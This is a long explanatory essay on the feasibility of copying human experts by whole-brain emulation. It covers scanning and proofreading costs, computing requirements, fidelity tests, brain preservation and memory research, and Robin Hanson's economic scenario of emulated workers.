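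The alternative is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel and images it with light microscopes. The sharpest version for tracing neurons, LICONN, expands tissue about 16-fold in each direction, which multiplies its volume by about 4,100. A human brain treated this way would fill nearly five cubic metres.

LICONN's developers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope running day and night could image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. Another microscope, ExA-SPIM, collects voxels about 56 times as fast, but its images are much too blurry for tracing every neuron. The table applies these speeds to whole brains.

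| Method | Starting point | Microscope-years for a mouse | Microscope-years for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Wellcome Trust: 20 machines for five years | 100 | 240,000 |
| Electron microscopy | Zanichelli and colleagues: 40 to 50 machines for five years | 200 to 250 | 480,000 to 600,000 |
| Expansion microscopy as demonstrated | LICONN: 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours | 370 | 890,000 |
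| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | LICONN's sharpness at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 |

So expansion microscopy is not yet faster than electron microscopy. It could become faster with the machine in the last row of the table, which nobody has built, although engineers are working on lenses that would bring ExA-SPIM closer to the necessary sharpness. An ExA-SPIM system costs between $175,000 and $250,000. If the new machines cost the same, the 16,000 needed to scan one human brain in a year would cost between $2.8 billion and $4 billion, excluding staff, the building and chemicals. The calculation assumes that the microscopes run without a break and image each piece of tissue only once.

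Once may not be enough. Electron microscope images are grey and reveal little about the molecules that help to determine a synapse's strength. With expanded tissue, technicians can stain particular proteins, photograph them, and stain again for others. Researchers have located more than 20 proteins in one specimen in this way, but each extra round adds imaging time. Schons concedes that an accurate model might turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels. Whoever scans an expert will have to choose the labels beforehand, because the process uses up the brain. (Whether the expert's memories survive the chemical fixing in the first place is a separate problem.)

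### Proofreading

The tracing software sometimes mistakenly breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins two separate neurons. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fruit fly neuron but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 3.4 trillion hours, or a year of full-time work by about 1.7 billion people. This overstates the work somewhat, since most neurons in a human brain are tiny cells in the cerebellum, which should be quicker to check, but large human neurons could well take longer than a mouse's.

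Proofreading also accounted for most of the Wellcome Trust's cost estimate for the mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years.

Schons thinks these figures are already out of date because of expansion microscopy and two inventions that make proofreading easier. One is PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research that was trained on thousands of correct reconstructions to recognise what real neurons look like. It can reject a proposed join that would create an implausible neuron, and it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. The other, from the non-profit E11 Bio, makes neurons produce random combinations of 18 proteins. Each cell then has something like its own colour under the microscope, so software can match two fragments of it across a gap. In a test on mouse tissue, automatic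 tracing was eight times as accurate as with single-colour methods.

Schons now thinks that a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million. For a human brain, an 80-fold saving would still leave 43 billion hours of work, so software would have to do practically all of the checking. Many specialists expect this to happen soon, Schons writes, and it is the part of the process where progress in AI helps most directly. The protein labels also have a drawback for copying an expert, because living neurons have to make the proteins from genes that a virus carries into them. The expert would therefore need gene therapy throughout the brain some time before dying.

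### Running the model

To run a brain model, a computer has to store and keep updating the state of every neuron and synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron in a mouse. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes), in line with Schons's estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes. The model would be about a million times smaller than the images used to build it.

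Estimates of the number of calculations are much less consistent. Schons estimates that a simple model neuron needs one to ten million operations per second, which gives a total of between 0.1 and 0.9 × 10^18 per second for a human brain, but elsewhere in the same essay he puts the total at about 10 × 10^18.

He and Zanichelli and colleagues agree, however, that arithmetic is not the main obstacle. Chips can calculate faster than they can fetch data from memory. Suppose 20,000 chips share a two-petabyte model, so that each holds 100 gigabytes, and each chip can read three terabytes per second from its memory. Each chip then needs 33 milliseconds to read its share once. If the model has to update every synapse every millisecond of simulated time, it will run at least 33 times slower than a real brain, however fast the chips can calculate.

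Programmers can avoid most of this reading by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Neurons in a rodent's cortex fire perhaps four times a second on average, so only about one in 250 fires in any millisecond. But each spike must reach neurons on other chips, often thousands of them, on time. A brain carries these signals in parallel along billions of separate fibres, whereas in a data centre they queue for a limited number of cables, leaving the chips idle until they arrive.

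Memory also sets a minimum size for the machine. A widely used type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model of 1 to 3 petabytes needs 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Schons estimates 20,000 for the simplest possible neurons. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes would reduce the range to between 3,500 and 10,400. A model that could learn would have to keep extra information about each synapse, such as how recently it was active. If that raised the total to between 3 and 5 petabytes, running one copy of one person would take 37,500 to 62,500 of the 80-gigabyte chips. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, also thinks a human emulation would need roughly a whole data centre. The price of an hour with an emulated expert would depend on how fast chips get cheaper.

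In 2024, according to Schons, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 chips. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, mainly because communication between chips slowed it down. At that speed, an emulated doctor would need an hour to give a 30-second answer.

The Fudan model shows that a computer can handle the numbers, but it is far from an emulation. The team estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one of its own members, which is far too coarse to show them. Each model neuron had an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. A more recent model of a whole mouse cortex is smaller but more densely connected. Health Tech World's *Massive virtual brain allows researchers to study disease like never before* (2025) gives it nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, or about 2,600 each. Its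 makers want to use it to study how seizures start and how diseases such as Alzheimer's spread, and a model of a typical mouse is enough for that.

### Costs and dates

Schons has published some of the most specific forecasts. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, in three to eight years, given about $100 million in funding. If that works, his optimistic estimate is that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human brain emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s.

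He gives these numbers very wide margins. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50, which would move the later date to the end of the century. The Allen Institute also says that human emulation is probably a few decades away. This is hardly independent support, since one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons.

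The budget of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation looks low even compared with Schons's other figures. Extrapolating from the mouse, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, assuming that software takes over the proofreading. That covers only the wiring, so staying within the emulation budget would require prices to fall a long way. A $1 billion human connectome would require a price of one cent per neuron. Connectomes of small animals now cost about $100 per neuron, and in rodents proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

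Schons expects fast progress in AI to speed up some steps enormously, which could bring the dates forward. But he doubts that these gains will multiply along a chain of dozens of steps, many of which involve handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. He adds that the field depends on tacit knowledge that people acquire over years of laboratory work. His argument is reasonable for the scanning, where AI can't shorten the time that gels need. It is weaker for the other half of the problem, working out how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, because that largely involves finding patterns in data.

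For copying experts, the cost of each later scan matters more than the cost of the first. The brain Schons projects for the late 2040s would be generic, so copying a particular surgeon would require scanning her brain. He estimates that each human connectome after the first would cost tens of billions of dollars, again at current prices, and at that price very few experts would ever be copied.

### Is it the same expert?

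Buyers of a working emulation of a surgeon will want to know whether it is a good copy of that person or just a plausible surgeon. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the original person, and they propose measuring it with a large set of tests at two levels.

At the lower level, researchers would compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how strongly groups of neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose mistakes that no one would notice in conversation. If the simulation's time steps are too long, for example, neurons start firing in synchrony when they shouldn't. Shortening the steps fixes this, but halving them roughly doubles the computing required. With a human subject, nobody can record most of the original's neurons while she is alive. Researchers could compare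 the copy with recordings from small patches of her brain, or with what is normal for people in general, but only those recordings would be specific to her.

The higher level of testing compares the emulation's behaviour with the original person's. Linssen and Koene list dozens of established psychological tests, including mazes, peg boards, the recall of complicated drawings and tasks that require people to change strategy when the rules change. They add questions about personal memories and aptitude tests in the person's own field. The emulation should match the original's scores, including low ones, so a copy of a dyslexic surgeon should also be dyslexic.

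It is easy to set too low a standard for how closely an emulation must match the original expert. Suppose two radiologists decide whether each of a set of scans shows a tumour, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the scans, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Real experts would agree more often, because they find the same scans difficult. If an emulation of one radiologist agrees with her 85% of the time, that is therefore poor evidence that it is a copy of her. A better standard is how often she agrees with herself when she sees the same scans again a few months later. Her own tests have to be done before her brain is scanned, since there will be no original to test afterwards.

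For a sharper test, the examiners could ask about events that she never wrote down but that a relative can confirm. A good emulation should remember about as much as she did. A partial failure would also be informative. Linssen and Koene point out that if the tracing software misses synapses, the copy may lose or distort some memories, as a patient with amnesia does.

The tests also need to last long enough to detect a failure to learn. A fixed-weight model, whose synapses never change, might pass an afternoon of examinations, and the failure would become obvious only if the examiners taught it something and came back a week later. But someone who wakes up without a biological body may well change in personality and goals during the wait. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest running a first set of tests immediately after the upload, so that examiners don't confuse faults in the copying with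 the person's reaction to it.

Even a perfect score would leave room for doubt. Linssen and Koene call passing a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient, partly because scientists and society will keep revising which tests to use. Different internal settings can also produce the same results, a weakness critics found in the Blue Brain model. An AI system trained on thousands of the radiologist's past decisions might reproduce her habits, including her mistakes, without any model of her brain. That could be good enough for a patient who only wants her opinion on a scan. But the system would not be an emulation, and there would be no reason to expect it to think as she would about a disease new to both of them.

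### Stanford's digital brain

On 2 November 2026 Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging. According to the institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team wants one model, trained on data from many people, that can predict how a human brain will respond to a sight, a task, a disease or a treatment. The Transmitter's report uses the phrase "digital twin of the human brain", but the project does not aim to copy a particular person.

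The volunteers' tasks will include watching scenes with sound, directing their attention, making judgements from memory and describing what they experienced. The team will record them with two kinds of scanner, one after the other. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, explains that each makes up for the other's weakness. Functional MRI is good at showing where activity occurs but poor at showing when. The second scanner, a helmet that detects the tiny magnetic fields produced by neurons' electrical currents, is accurate to the millisecond but poor at locating the source. In November the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit volunteers.

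The MRI machine resolves details about a millimetre across, and a cubic millimetre of the human sample described earlier held some 16,000 neurons. The institute proposes that a model trained to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behaviour, might infer finer detail than either scan contains, and it hopes to rival recordings made with instruments inside the brain. The team plans to test this hypothesis against data kept out of the training and against simpler models. Even if the hypothesis holds, such recordings have limits. The best ones from mice cover only about a million neurons, and they capture activity, not the strengths of synapses.

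This may not matter for the project's medical aims. Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, asks where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one, and a good statistical model could help answer that without containing anybody's memories. The longer-term plans include identifying differences between patients, so the model may eventually say something about individuals. But 14,000 hours shared among roughly 100 people is about 140 hours each, mostly spent on tasks anyone can do. If one of the volunteers is a surgeon, those hours will draw on very little of what she knows about surgery.

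## A preserved brain: whether an expert's memories and skills can be read from fixed tissue

A destructive scan can recover what a surgeon learned only if the physical trace of it survives the chemical fixing beforehand. There is good evidence that fixing can preserve a brain's wiring, but it is much less certain that the wiring holds her skill or that anyone could read the skill from it.

### Fixing a brain and keeping it

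Neuroscientists routinely fix brains with aldehydes, a family of chemicals that includes formaldehyde, but they had no proven way to keep a whole fixed brain intact for a century. Cryonicists, who store the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, had the opposite problem. They could keep tissue cold indefinitely, but the antifreeze they pumped in first drew water out of the cells and shrivelled them. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which researchers at the company 21st Century Medicine published in 2015, fixes the tissue first so that it can withstand the antifreeze:

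1. A pump takes over from the heart and washes the blood out of the brain's vessels.
2. The pump sends glutaraldehyde through the same vessels. It links neighbouring proteins together, which locks the structure in place and halts the cells' metabolism. Nobody can reverse this step.
3. Over several hours, technicians slowly add antifreeze.
4. They cool the brain to −135 °C. Because of the antifreeze, no ice forms and the brain turns solid like glass.

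The third step was the hardest to get right, according to *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026), an account by Nectome, which the method's lead researcher later co-founded. Antifreeze does not easily cross from the blood vessels into the brain, and pumping for longer did not solve the problem.

The Brain Preservation Foundation offered prizes for preserving the connectome of a whole mammal brain in a way that should last more than 100 years. 21st Century Medicine won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit brain and the large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig brain.

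The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes how Hayworth checked the pig's brain. He watched the laboratory rewarm it and cut it up, then took samples away to image. He imaged one more or less randomly chosen spot in each of four slices, plus several other regions. The synapses looked as good as those in ordinary laboratory tissue, and the neurons' branches appeared traceable. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing. The published images of the four spots cover less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre in total, so any conclusion about the whole brain depends on the rest resembling the samples.

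The rules of the Brain Preservation Foundation's large-mammal prize required only that the connectome survive. Entrants did not have to show that the preserved tissue still held anything the pig had learned, and the pig could not be tested because fixation rules out biological revival. In its prize announcement, *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the foundation said that one laboratory demonstration was not enough quality control for a procedure on humans, and that it did not support offering the method to patients.

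### From the laboratory to the deathbed

The prize-winning procedure began while the animal was alive and unconscious. With a person, the law requires technicians to wait until the patient has been declared dead, and by then the brain is already deteriorating. Nectome spent years adapting the method. Its experiments on rats suggested that technicians must start pumping in the preservative within about twelve minutes of the heart stopping, and that the patient needs a blood thinner beforehand. In a preprint released in March 2026, the company reported preserving a pig's brain after death, with surgery that took four and a half minutes. The neurons in the images look traceable. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that Nectome is preparing to offer the procedure to terminally ill people.

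The human results so far are much worse. Nectome's best human brain came from a 46-year-old man who had donated his body to research, and the pumping began about 90 minutes after his death. Hayworth did not think anyone could trace the neurons in the images. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a 2026 case report, describes a woman's brain that doctors removed 20 hours after her assisted suicide and then soaked in fixative. Synapses were still visible in a small sample, but the tissue around them was full of holes.

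A brain can also look well preserved when it isn't. Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues (2026) pumped fixative mixed with dehydrating agents through the brains of three human donors and a dog (*Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion*). The fluid seemed to have spread well, both to the naked eye and on medical scans, but electron microscopy showed that the cells had shrunk and their membranes were distorted.

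Storage matters too, because a scan may have to identify proteins as well as trace the connections between neurons. Fixed tissue can keep its shape in liquid for decades, but some of its molecules gradually stop binding the antibodies that researchers use to label them. This is one reason Garrood, Keberle and colleagues published a protocol for storing whole fixed brains in the cold (*Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, 2026).

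Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page already advertises a simpler service, chemical fixing for $45,000, usually done by technicians who fly out and work at a funeral home near the patient. They seem unlikely to meet a twelve-minute limit often. If Nectome is right about that limit, only experts who know when they are going to die, in places that allow assisted dying, could expect their brains to be traceable. The brain of a surgeon who died in a car crash, for example, would probably be preserved too late.

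A rival approach preserves brain tissue without fixing it, in the hope that the tissue might work again. IFLScience's *Can cryopreserved brains be brought back?* reports that researchers recovered some electrical activity from mouse brain tissue after cooling it to a glassy state and rewarming it. This result does not test whether memories survive the process.

### Where a memory is

Long-term memories do not depend on continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their memories when they wake. The memories must be stored in something more durable, which most neuroscientists think is the pattern and strength of the synapses.

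The best-known evidence comes from experiments on engrams, the physical traces of particular memories. Researchers teach a mouse to fear a certain box and make the neurons that are active during the learning sensitive to light. Later they put the mouse somewhere harmless and shine light on those neurons, and the mouse freezes as if it were back in the box. This shows which cells can bring back a memory, but not what in or between those cells stores it.

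Other experiments change synapses directly, and *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviews several. In one, researchers created a fear memory by pairing a shock with stimulation of a pathway that normally carries sound. Weakening that pathway's synapses made the animal forget, and strengthening them again brought the memory back. In another, two memories shared some neurons, and changing the synapses for one memory left the other intact. In a third, the most relevant to a surgeon's manual skill, researchers erased a newly learned movement by weakening the synapses that had grown stronger during practice.

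The case is still incomplete. The most demanding test would be to make the same changes to the synapses of an untrained animal and find that it now had the memory, and Abraham and colleagues found very little evidence that anyone could do that. They also describe four results that suggest some memory lies inside cells:

- After mice had learned to fear a place, a drug that blocks the making of new proteins gave them amnesia and removed the strengthening of synapses that researchers could measure. Switching on the right neurons with light still produced the fear.
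- Sea slugs recovered a lost memory after a little retraining, too little to teach an untrained slug, although the synapses that grew during the original training had apparently gone.
- Some neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement, learned the interval between two signals. The timing seemed to come from within the cells and not from the network around them.
- Researchers trained sea slugs with electric shocks, extracted RNA (a molecule that cells copy from their genes) from their nervous systems and injected it into untrained slugs. The untrained slugs then reacted more strongly to touch, as the trained ones did.

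These results challenge the idea of copying an expert to different degrees. The mouse experiment is compatible with memory being stored in the wiring. Learning may create new connections between particular cells, and the strength of those connections may only determine how easily the memory comes back. The RNA experiment is the hardest to reconcile with storage in synapses, but it transferred only a general jumpiness, which is far less specific than knowing how to find an airway, and earlier reports of memory transfer in the 1960s failed to replicate. If memories are stored inside cells, it is also hard to explain how a neuron with thousands of synapses could keep track of which ones to strengthen. The cerebellum result worries me more for skills, which depend heavily on timing, than for facts.

 

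If part of a memory is stored inside cells, the preserved brain might still contain it. The leading candidate is a pattern of small chemical tags on a neuron's DNA, and researchers expect fixing to keep DNA, proteins and fats roughly where they were. The tags would be difficult to scan because electron microscope images don't show them, so another method would have to read them in billions of cells.

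Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a wiring diagram leaves out important information, chiefly about neuromodulators and hormones. He does not claim that memories lie inside cells. In the worm, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. In people, testosterone and cortisol levels help predict aggression, and drugs can quickly make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering any connections, which would mean that wiring alone doesn't determine mood.

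Mandelbaum sees two possibilities. Either consciousness depends on our particular biology, in which case software can't reproduce it, or the details that matter are smaller than neurons, in which case a scan has to capture far more than its promoters assume. He adds that a copy without feelings might have no desires, and that without desires it would do nothing. An emulated surgeon might therefore know how to operate but not want to.

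This objection is strong against uploading a connectome alone, but weaker against an emulation that includes neuromodulators, which Schons says is necessary. The builders might not need the exact level of each chemical at the moment of death, since people remain themselves as their levels change. But they would need to know how the expert's neurons respond to those chemicals, and that information has to come from the scan or from other people's brains.

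### What neuroscientists expect

In 2016 a group of memory researchers wrote of a "clear consensus" that memories lie in particular sets of synapses. To check whether neuroscientists agreed, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024 (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference.

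Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than finer molecular details. But only 45.6% thought that someone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included its molecules, and 32.1% thought not.

The researchers then asked for probabilities, telling people to assume that the preservation had gone perfectly:

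| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Would a preserved brain hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could someone build an emulation with the original's long-term memories from a preserved brain, plus recordings from other members of the species? | 40% |
| Could they do it if they also had recordings from that individual's own brain cells? | 62% |

Answers to the first question clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents held a view near the median. The first two medians are also almost the same, which is odd because rebuilding all of an animal's remembered behaviour should be much harder than decoding one memory. Some respondents may have seen the matter as all or nothing. Others admitted in their comments that they were guessing.

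The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. The 2125 date is far later than Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s.

Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, and they may differ from those who didn't. All three authors work on brain preservation or write about it. For expertise, the survey's biggest gap is that its questions covered long-term memory in general, without separating skills from memories of events. It therefore can't show whether neuroscientists think a surgeon's dexterity is as likely to survive as her memory of medical school.

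### Reading a memory from dead tissue

No one appears to have decoded a learned memory from a static connectome. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues still treated such decoding as a future test in 2025, and the pig experiments of 2026 examined only structure.

In a simple first test, researchers could train some mice to turn left in a maze and others to turn right, preserve and scan their brains, and give the scans to a colleague who didn't know which mouse was which. If the colleague did much better than chance on brains that had played no part in developing the method, a memory would have survived the process in readable form. The colleague would still have recovered only one left-or-right choice per mouse, far less than what a surgeon knows.

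Neuroscientists have no code for reading memories from brain tissue, and they don't agree on which features of a synapse would encode them. Biologists have such a code for DNA, and know which three-letter sequences stand for which building blocks of a protein. A faithful enough emulation might use the memories without anyone having to decode them, but its builders would still need to know which features to copy.

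### A copy that can keep learning

Even if the scan captures everything the surgeon knew, a copy with fixed synaptic weights could not learn to use new drugs and instruments. To make the copy learn, its builders would need to know the rules by which synapses change, and these rules operate on several timescales at once.

| Timescale | What changes |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Neurons fire. The order in which two of them fire can decide whether the synapse between them later strengthens or weakens |
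| Tenths of a second to seconds | A synapse becomes briefly more or less effective after heavy use |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken for longer, using proteins the cell already has |
| Days | New proteins make the changes last |
| Weeks or longer | Changes in gene activity sustain them, while some synapses grow and others disappear |

The rules for how synapses change are complicated even in the best-studied cases. Typically, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. But Abraham and colleagues note that the result varies with the brain region and the experiment. Neuromodulators can shift the result toward strengthening or weakening, and a synapse's recent history affects how easily it will change again.

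A destructive scan is little help in finding the rules by which synapses change, because it records each synapse only once. It may show how strong a synapse was at death, but not how it would have responded to another week of practice. Researchers can watch some synapses in living mice through a window in the skull, but they see only a small part of the brain, and the surgery may disturb what they are measuring. Estimates of how many synapses the cortex replaces range from 4% a month to 40% in eight days. The alternative is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and destructively scan a batch at each of several times. This gives averages across different cells, in conditions quite unlike those in a working brain.

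The rules may at least be similar from person to person. If so, researchers could work them out once by studying many brains, and use the expert's scan only as the starting point. The rules would have to be almost exactly right, because small errors add up. For example, an invented rule might strengthen a synapse by 1% after one kind of event and weaken it by 1% after another. After 1,000 of each, the synapse would have about 90% of its original strength. If the copy's rule weakened it by 0.9% instead, the synapse would end up about two and a half times as strong as it began. Brains have ways of correcting such drift, and the model would need those too.

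Old skills would be at risk as well as new learning. Recalling a memory can make it temporarily unstable, and the brain then has to store it again. A copy with a slightly wrong learning rule might therefore damage the surgeon's technique a little with each use.

A copy with faulty learning rules could seem normal at first. If its fast signalling were accurate, it would speak fluently and recognise its old colleagues from the first day. Over time, it might become more anxious, more reckless or slower to learn from its mistakes. Some drugs have comparable effects. Some sedatives make it harder to form new memories, and some antidepressants change how people process emotion, yet the people who take them remain coherent and recognisable. Linssen and Koene's immediate tests would come too early to detect a slow change in the copy, and in later tests examiners could mistake it for the surgeon's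 reaction to waking up as software. A larger error could push the model into activity that no living brain produces, which would be easier to spot.

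## Copying the best workers: Robin Hanson's economy of emulated people

Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, has been working out for more than thirty years what would happen if technicians could scan an expert's brain faithfully and run the result cheaply. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that copies of a few people could fill a large share of all jobs, and Hanson (2016) expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is his abbreviation for an emulated person). Expert work becomes very cheap in his scenario, but that doesn't settle who could buy it, and the process he describes would never start at today's hardware prices.

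### The contract lawyer

Hanson's example in the 1994 paper is a contract lawyer who already exists as software. Someone offers to pay for a second copy of her. The copy would start with all her training, but the original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would have to support itself. Hanson thinks she might agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. She might agree even if the copy started out in debt for its hardware, as long as it could earn enough to repay the loan.

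The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the extra lawyers have pushed wages down to the lowest income at which she would still agree to another. Even if most lawyers found the idea repellent, a few willing ones would be enough, provided there were too many of them to collude on wages. Hanson concludes that a large fraction of contract lawyers would end up being copies of whichever one will work for least.

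Suppose a human contract lawyer charges $200 an hour, and running an emulated person costs $10 for every hour of its life, asleep or awake. If it works 12 hours in every 24, as Hanson expects, each hour of work costs $20. The first copy earns $180 an hour more than it costs, so it can pay off a large loan quickly. When competition has cut the price to $100, the margin on a new copy is still $80 an hour. Copying stops only when the price gets close to $20, plus whatever extra pay the most willing lawyer insists on. In *The Age of Em*, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once people can hire copies of 1,000 different humans, which in this example means between $20 and $80 an hour.

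Training gets cheap for a different reason: copies share its cost. Suppose it costs $500,000 to teach the lawyer a new field of law, and each copy of her will then practise for 10,000 hours. If only one copy works in the field, the teaching adds $50 to the cost of each hour. If she learns the field first and then becomes 10,000 copies, it adds half a cent. Hanson concludes that most wage premiums disappear, so an hour of a surgeon's time would cost about the same as anyone else's.

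Hanson compares one exception to the software business, where companies charge far more than the cost of an extra copy because they have to recover what they spent on the first. A family of copies could do the same by jointly limiting its numbers. If one doctor had a skill that nobody else could match, her copies could keep the price high until someone matched it, and cheap copying would do little for her patients.

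### Short lives and fast ones

Hanson calls a copy that exists for a single workday or less a "spur". It starts rested and stops before it needs to sleep, so in the example an hour of its work costs $10 instead of $20. Replacing someone who works eight hours a day with spurs would save two-thirds. He expects spurs to do most of the work in such an economy, often on tasks that take about an hour. He also thinks the people involved would see a spur's end as something like forgetting an afternoon, though it is debatable whether anyone can agree to that on a copy's behalf.

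The disadvantage is that whatever the spur learned about the client disappears with it. When a reader suggested turning copies off after each task, Hanson himself objected that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers and tools, and this is certainly true of diagnosticians.

Running a copy faster changes the delivery time more than the price. Hanson assumes that hardware costs rise in proportion to speed over a very wide range. A client who needs 1,000 hours of legal work could therefore pay $10,000 and have it in six weeks from a copy running at human speed, or in an hour from one running 1,000 times faster. He assumes the faster speed is typical. The same rule makes retirement cheap, because a copy running at a thousandth of human speed would cost one cent an hour.

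In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Hanson told Horgan, in an interview in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the workers would descend from "a few hundred humans". In 1994 he thought the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every job if scanning a new person cost much more than copying someone already scanned. That condition looks likely to hold, since Schons estimates that each further human connectome would cost tens of billions of dollars at current prices.

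Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, because employers would want skills they could use immediately. He expects employers to prefer scans of young people later, because the young have more capacity left to learn. He thinks brains grow inflexible after a few centuries of experience, even when they run as software. So employers might scan a surgeon for her existing skills early on, but most expertise would eventually come from training emulated people after the scan.

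### Three hundred apprentices

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, takes the training argument further in the Cold Takes post *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. Emulated people could copy themselves hundreds of times, try different ways of gaining a skill, and then make many copies of the most successful version. The others could retire to a pleasant virtual life, run slowly to save money.

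Suppose a surgeon has a 1% chance of mastering a difficult operation in 2,000 hours of practice. If 300 copies of her try and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. At $10 an hour for each copy, the whole attempt costs $6 million, and afterwards every hospital can have a copy of the one who succeeded.

However, the independence is doubtful. All 300 start with the same talents and weaknesses, so if poor spatial memory makes the operation hard for her, every copy will probably fail for the same reason. Their results can differ only because of teaching, practice and luck. Hanson therefore wants high variance among trainees, since employers keep only the best one, and low variance among workers. The examiners also need a reliable test, because the top score out of 300 partly reflects luck.

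Even a failed attempt might teach the trainers something. When two human students learn from different teachers, their results may differ because the students differ. Two copies of one student start out the same, which is why Karnofsky expects experiments on people to become much smaller and cheaper. He concedes that emulated people may be poor substitutes in jobs that require physical abilities or meeting people face to face, and surgery requires both. He considers this a minor limit on economic growth, but it would rule out some of the experts people most need.

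### Who could afford the expert

Buyers of legal or medical advice gain most obviously, since the price in the example falls from $200 an hour to nearer $20. But Hanson also expects humans to lose the ability to earn wages. A retired teacher with savings would benefit from the lower price, but someone who had lived from one pay cheque to the next would have no wages to pay for advice.

Hanson answers that total wealth would rise enough to make everyone better off. The lenders who finance copies would collect a large part of what the copies earn, and the lenders' shareholders could stop working and still get richer. People with a mixture of assets would benefit, but a lawyer whose main asset is her training would not, so Hanson advises people to diversify beforehand, for example by selling part of their future wages. To help those who still lose out, he would rather governments taxed copies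 than banned them, though he notes that, oddly, each copy would be poorer than the people receiving the money.

How much people gain as owners depends heavily on growth. Hanson assumes in the book that the economy would double every month, partly because factories could make new workers as fast as new machines. Shares worth $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year if they kept pace. Hanson expects the human share of wealth to fall, however, so people's holdings would presumably grow more slowly than that. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, calls monthly doubling the book's craziest claim in his 2016 review for Econlib. He thinks ordinary bottlenecks such as zoning laws would prevent it, and he would be amazed if emulated people even doubled the world's growth rate. At 6% a year, roughly double the present rate, the shares would gain $60 in a year, too little to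 replace a salary.

Caplan's second worry about the owners is that emulated people might seize their property. If emulated people live through thousands of years in one calendar year, they pass through perhaps 100 generations. Even if each generation has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance that one of them does so within the year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 40%. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He argues that people today don't rob pensioners, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and partly because they have social ties to pensioners. Emulated people might hold back for the same reasons. The comparison is imperfect, since workers today expect to become pensioners, whereas emulated people will never become biological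 humans. Hanson concedes this in the book, but points out that retired copies would be vulnerable in similar ways.

### Asking the same lawyer three times

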